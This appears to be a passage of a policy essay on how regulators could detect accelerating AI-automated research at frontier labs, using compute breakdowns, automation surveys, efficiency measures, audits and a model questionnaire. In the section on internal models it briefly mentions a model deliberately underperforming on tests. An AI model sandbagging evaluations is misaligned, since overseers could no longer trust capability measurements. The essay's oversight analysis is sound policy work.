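If compute stays fixed, labour has to grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace of research. If compute grows too, doubling both is enough. After allowing for growth in compute, Tadepalli finds that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, which would mean that AI raised Anthropic's pace to less than 1.5 times its old level.

His argument depends on how much Anthropic increased its R&D compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw internal figures on training compute in each area of Anthropic's work and found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. None of the compute rules would have revealed the size of the increase in R&D compute either, because they cover models and clusters.

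People who follow the field closely had not expected the result. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Greenblatt had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speedup for the year.

According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could see a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR added models that Anthropic had not released.

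Anthropic's public risk report in August gave a partial warning. It put the speedup from AI at less than twofold but did not make clear how close to two the estimate was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

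Compute filings appear to have played no part in any of this. The methods that Lifland and colleagues list use METR's findings, staff surveys, capability scores and a graph of automation that Anthropic chose to publish. Anthropic may have described the speedup in its summaries to California, but those are confidential.

Anthropic mentioned the acceleration in one government filing, the prospectus (S-1) it had to file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. Cotra noted that in the week of METR's report, Anthropic stated in the S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.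 Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

A lab that stayed private would not have had to file an S-1. This S-1 also did not give officials the evidence that Anthropic had redacted from METR's report, and Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena that evidence.

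## What would a rule have to ask for to reveal acceleration?

By subpoenaing Anthropic's redacted evidence, Congress would learn about one lab at one time. To notice acceleration at any large lab, a government would need the same few facts from all of them at regular intervals. Two papers published in spring 2026 list facts it could ask for. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 metrics and judged how sensitive each would be and how hard to collect. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) proposed a template for internal-use reports that would suit California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice.

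### How a lab divides its computing

Chan and colleagues propose that labs measure how many operations go to evaluation, experiments, internal inference, customers' inference and each stage of training. Comparing internal inference with customers' inference could help separate automated research from ordinary growth. Delaney and colleagues suggest a more direct measure, which compares how much compute goes to experiments designed and coded by people and how much goes to those designed and coded by AI models.

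Here is how a lab with a fixed fleet might fill in such a form before and after its agents took over most of the research:

| Use of the lab's operations | First quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs for new products | 16% | 16% |
| Experiments designed by people | 20% | 5% |
| Experiments designed by agents | 4% | 34% |
| Research agents' inference | 1% | 3% |
| Customers' inference | 59% | 42% |

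A compute filing would be the same in both quarters, but on this form agents' share of experiment compute rises from 17% to 87%.

The figures could still mislead. Running agents more efficiently would shrink their share of the computing while they did the same work, and a fall in customer demand would raise that share. Labs also organise research differently, so one may count as an "experiment" what another counts as an "evaluation". Comparing each lab with its own past avoids some of these problems.

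Labs would object that the form reveals their strategy, and Chan and colleagues agree that it is highly sensitive. They suggest that governments collect the information confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. But totals could hide acceleration at a single lab, which is what a government most needs to see. If agents' share of experiments rose from 10% to 60% at one of six equally large labs and stayed at 10% at the others, the average would rise only to about 18%. Officials would need each lab's figures, even if they published only the average.

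Spies or competitors might steal the filings. A thief who got percentages like those in the table would learn where a lab was putting its effort, but not how its methods work. Holding such percentages is therefore much less dangerous than holding the training code or model weights that some proposals would let officials request.

A simpler figure is the share of research spending that goes on computing. Labs already have it in their accounts, so it would be easy to report, but it is a weak signal of acceleration. A lab that spends $9 billion on research computing and $3 billion on staff and everything else has a share of 75%. If it doubles its computing budget to pay for larger training runs, the share rises to 86%, regardless of whether people or AI systems do the research.

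### How much of the research AI does

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls measures of AI's contribution to AI research the most direct evidence on whether progress is about to speed up. OpenAI has published figures on delegated tasks, which shows that a lab can produce such measures. Delaney and colleagues would ask a company what fraction of the software tasks in its own codebase a model can complete. Chan and colleagues would also track how researchers spend their time, because a shift from writing code to reviewing agents' code is hard to see in a benchmark.

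Defining automation is a serious problem. Delaney and colleagues admit that nobody has settled how to count and weight tasks, or how much human review a task can receive and still count as autonomous. A lab that counts every small bug fix will report more automation than one that counts only finished projects. Regulators could still see a trend without a perfect definition if they let each lab keep its own reasonable one and required it to recalculate its old figures whenever the definition changed.

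Even an accurate share can give the wrong impression of speed. Researchers may need more automation just to maintain the current pace as the remaining problems get harder. And a single task that only people can do may hold back everything else. If research consists of steps that follow one another, and AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people, the whole process speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

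If s is 100, automating half the work doubles the pace, and automating 95% makes it about 17 times as fast. Automating the last 5%, which would look like a minor change in a filing, multiplies the speed almost sixfold, to 100 times the original pace. The speedups would be smaller in real labs, which work on many steps at once and run short of chips, but Chan and colleagues warn of the same pattern.

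A good rule would therefore ask separately about the work that people are likely to hand over to AI last, such as setting research priorities and approving large training runs. Chan and colleagues propose a short survey each time a lab makes such a decision. The survey would ask, for example, whether an AI system made recommendations that staff adopted without significant changes. Headcount is less useful because it might fall as agents replace researchers, or rise for a while as good assistants make each remaining person more valuable.

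Staff surveys are easy to run but subjective. Delaney and colleagues recommend that labs report the wording of each question, how they chose respondents and how long people took to answer. Redwood Research has asked Anthropic for some of these details.

It is also unclear whether labs would overstate or understate the figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that researchers at leading labs have reasons to emphasise AI's growing contribution. Chan and colleagues think companies might understate it for fear of government intervention. Overstatement seems more likely in a blog post, and understatement seems more likely in a filing to a regulator.

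### When a better model starts work inside

A lab's best internal model may be well ahead of the best one it sells. Delaney and colleagues expect this gap to widen, because a company may not want to give competitors a model that speeds up AI research. They propose that labs report internal models' scores on difficult benchmarks, often alongside public models' scores.

The gap is ambiguous without dates, because it also grows if a lab waits longer before each release. Each internal model's score and the date the lab began using it together show how fast the lab is improving. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year. If a lab's new internal model scores 0.28 higher than the one it began using six months earlier, the lab is improving at about the usual rate. If the same gain took three months, the lab is improving about twice as fast,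 even if it still releases a model every six months. The scores may be too low if a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

The IAPS proposal would require a lab to report on any model that poses a higher risk than anything it has released, because the model is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes its goals harder to check. If the lab finds that the model undermines its last safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use), it would have to update the safety case within 14 days. Otherwise the next report would be due three months after the last one.

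An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. If the 14-day reporting period had started on 24 February, a regulator would have had a report by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. The starting date was easy to identify because Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review before it let staff use the model.

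This trigger doesn't depend on training compute, which is a major advantage now that most of Anthropic's new models take fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But it could miss a lab that releases its best model immediately and then runs 100,000 copies of it as researchers, because the lab might argue that it had no riskier internal model to report. A rule requiring notice of wide internal use should therefore cover released models too, and should apply once a model starts launching experiments on its own.

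The IAPS proposal is mainly about safety. Labs would report on whether a model, or an employee with access to one, has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. The proposal lists measures of AI's contribution to research as evidence of means, but a lab may leave them out if it explains why. Labs would also have to include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, which might make them discuss automation they would otherwise leave out. To use the template to detect acceleration, a government would have to make a few of the research measures compulsory.

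Delaney and colleagues hope such reports would be a leading indicator of faster progress. Chan and colleagues caution that many of their own metrics are lagging indicators, because they measure automation that has already happened. Both can be right, since a lab may automate its research months before that work produces better models, which would give officials those months to act.

### Progress per unit of compute

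Most of the measures so far describe how a lab works. Chan and colleagues also propose measuring the result, which is how much less compute a lab needs each year to reach a fixed score, and Delaney and colleagues include the same measure. It comes closest to measuring research speed directly, and it would distinguish a lab with better methods from one that had only bought more chips.

Both groups express the gain as a percentage reduction, which would make a large acceleration look small. Officials should ask for the gain as a multiple instead. A sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency means that a lab needs 83% less compute for the same result. If the pace of improvement doubles, the yearly gain becomes 36-fold, but the reduction rises only to 97%.

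The measure doesn't show why efficiency rose, so a government would have to read it alongside the figures on who did the research. It also shows how much compute a lab needs to reach an old standard, which can fall even if the lab's best model hasn't improved.

A precise answer may require training extra models that the lab will never use, so cost is a reasonable objection. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting the exercise to improvements made after pre-training, or relying on tests and training runs the lab has already done. Most of the other figures would be cheaper to produce, since labs track their computing closely to plan and pay for it. But the total burden is uncertain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends reporting on internal models but does not estimate the staff time this would take.

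### Checking the answers

The same paper argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, partly because they must already publish safety frameworks. This argument is less convincing for reports about acceleration, since a truthful answer might bring restrictions. The paper accepts that outsiders can struggle to confirm a report without access to a lab's models and infrastructure.

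Outside auditors can get that access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models for the first risk assessment of such models across several companies. An auditor could also check a claim about agents fairly easily by sampling. If a lab says agents designed 30% of its experiments, the auditor can pick 200 at random from the job records and look up who designed each one. If the claim is true, the auditor would usually find that agents designed between 47 and 73 of them. If the real share were 60%, the auditor would find about 120.

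This works only if the job records are complete, which measurements of the chips can help check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of compute and its split between training and inference among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. Tamper-detecting meters could record how much power the chips draw and how they communicate. If the meters showed a third more activity than the job records, the auditor would know the records were incomplete. Meters can't show what a computation is for, so they would not replace the job records.

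More ambitious designs would build verification into the chips. Expert estimates for building a version that rival states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A government checking a lab on its own territory has an easier task, because it can send inspectors and order the lab to cooperate. The lab could still rent computing abroad, so officials would also need its contracts and bills.

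Government evaluators who work inside a company would see changes sooner than an auditor who visits once a year. If agents took over a team's experiments, the evaluators could see it that same week. But they would have to understand frontier research, and governments employ few people who do. Evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill, or hope to work there later, might also become reluctant to question it.

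Whistleblowers can report what no one thought to ask about, but a government can't control when they come forward. If a rule required labs to report agents' share of the work, a false answer would be a violation, which would give an engineer a stronger basis for reporting it.

### The accord and the bills of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed that each company would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31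 January 2027. By then, each company also aims to have held an independent board committee meeting to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments mentions the speed of research. An auditor hired to check safety controls might learn how many agents a lab runs, but would have no evident duty to tell the government. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments and could benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair when each lab chooses its own auditor.

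Three proposals before Congress are more demanding. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Who checks | Would it reach internal research use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An auditor hired by the company | Only if the auditor's instructions include it |
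| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent verification organisations | Unclear; it sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Probably not before release, which is when a model needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes; they would test models before internal deployment |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast companies' models grow in capability, or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Officials would have to measure capability growth to enforce a limit on it, so they would have a strong reason to ask the questions that compute rules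 leave out.

It would also give labs a strong reason to manipulate their answers. If a limit applied once agents designed half of a lab's experiments, the lab could have a researcher click "approve" on each design and count the design as human. Measures often stop working once they become targets. The best defence is to collect several measures that are hard to manipulate together. The researcher's click would lower the agents' reported share, but not how much inference they used or how quickly the lab's efficiency was rising. Officials could also use the figures to decide which labs to inspect, rather than to trigger automatic penalties.

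Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development, but would have little routine information for deciding when to use them.

Some advocates want similar coverage. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups called for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally. The letter focuses on catastrophic risk and loss of control. An examination before internal deployment would show what a model could do for a lab's research, but it would not show the model's actual contribution after deployment.

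### What officials might do with the answers

A government that knew which lab was accelerating could misuse the knowledge. It might press the lab for early access to its models for military or surveillance use, or pass what it learned to a favoured competitor. Once a lab's shares trade publicly, an official who knew its research had doubled in speed could profit by buying them.

These dangers are real, but keeping officials ignorant would leave the same knowledge with a few executives. Chan and colleagues warn that automated research could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to very few people. A law could limit what officials may do with the filings, record who opens them, ban those people from trading shares in AI companies, and give a legislative committee the right to see the same figures. These safeguards would not stop a government determined to break its own rules, which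 is a good reason to collect percentages and dates and leave the methods and model weights with the lab.

### A model questionnaire

An official with the power to question labs could send them the form below every quarter. The first item uses the cluster threshold from the revoked US order, but applies it to all of a company's chips combined.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. Do the chips you own or rent, at all sites together, have a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second? If so, answer every question, whatever the size of your training runs. | Does the activity trigger a duty? |
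| 2. What percentage of your operations went to training runs for new products, experiments designed by people, experiments designed by AI, research agents' inference, customers' inference and other uses? | Would the answer show acceleration? |
| 3. In how many decisions about research priorities and large training runs did staff adopt an AI system's recommendation without significant changes, and out of how many? | Would the answer show acceleration? |
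| 4. How many operations do you now need to reach the attached benchmark score, and how many did you need a year ago? | Would the answer show acceleration? |
| 5. When did each new model begin launching experiments on its own, and what did it score on the attached tests? Send this within 14 days of that date. | Does it arrive in time? |
| 6. Has the AI-designed share of your experiment compute risen by more than 20 percentage points since your last answer? If this happens between quarterly forms, tell us within 14 days. | Does it arrive in time? |
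| 7. Where can our auditor draw a random sample of your job records and compare the total with your power and cloud bills? | Can the recipient check it? |
| 8. Which definitions have you changed since your last answers, and what would those answers be under the new ones? | Can the recipient check it? |
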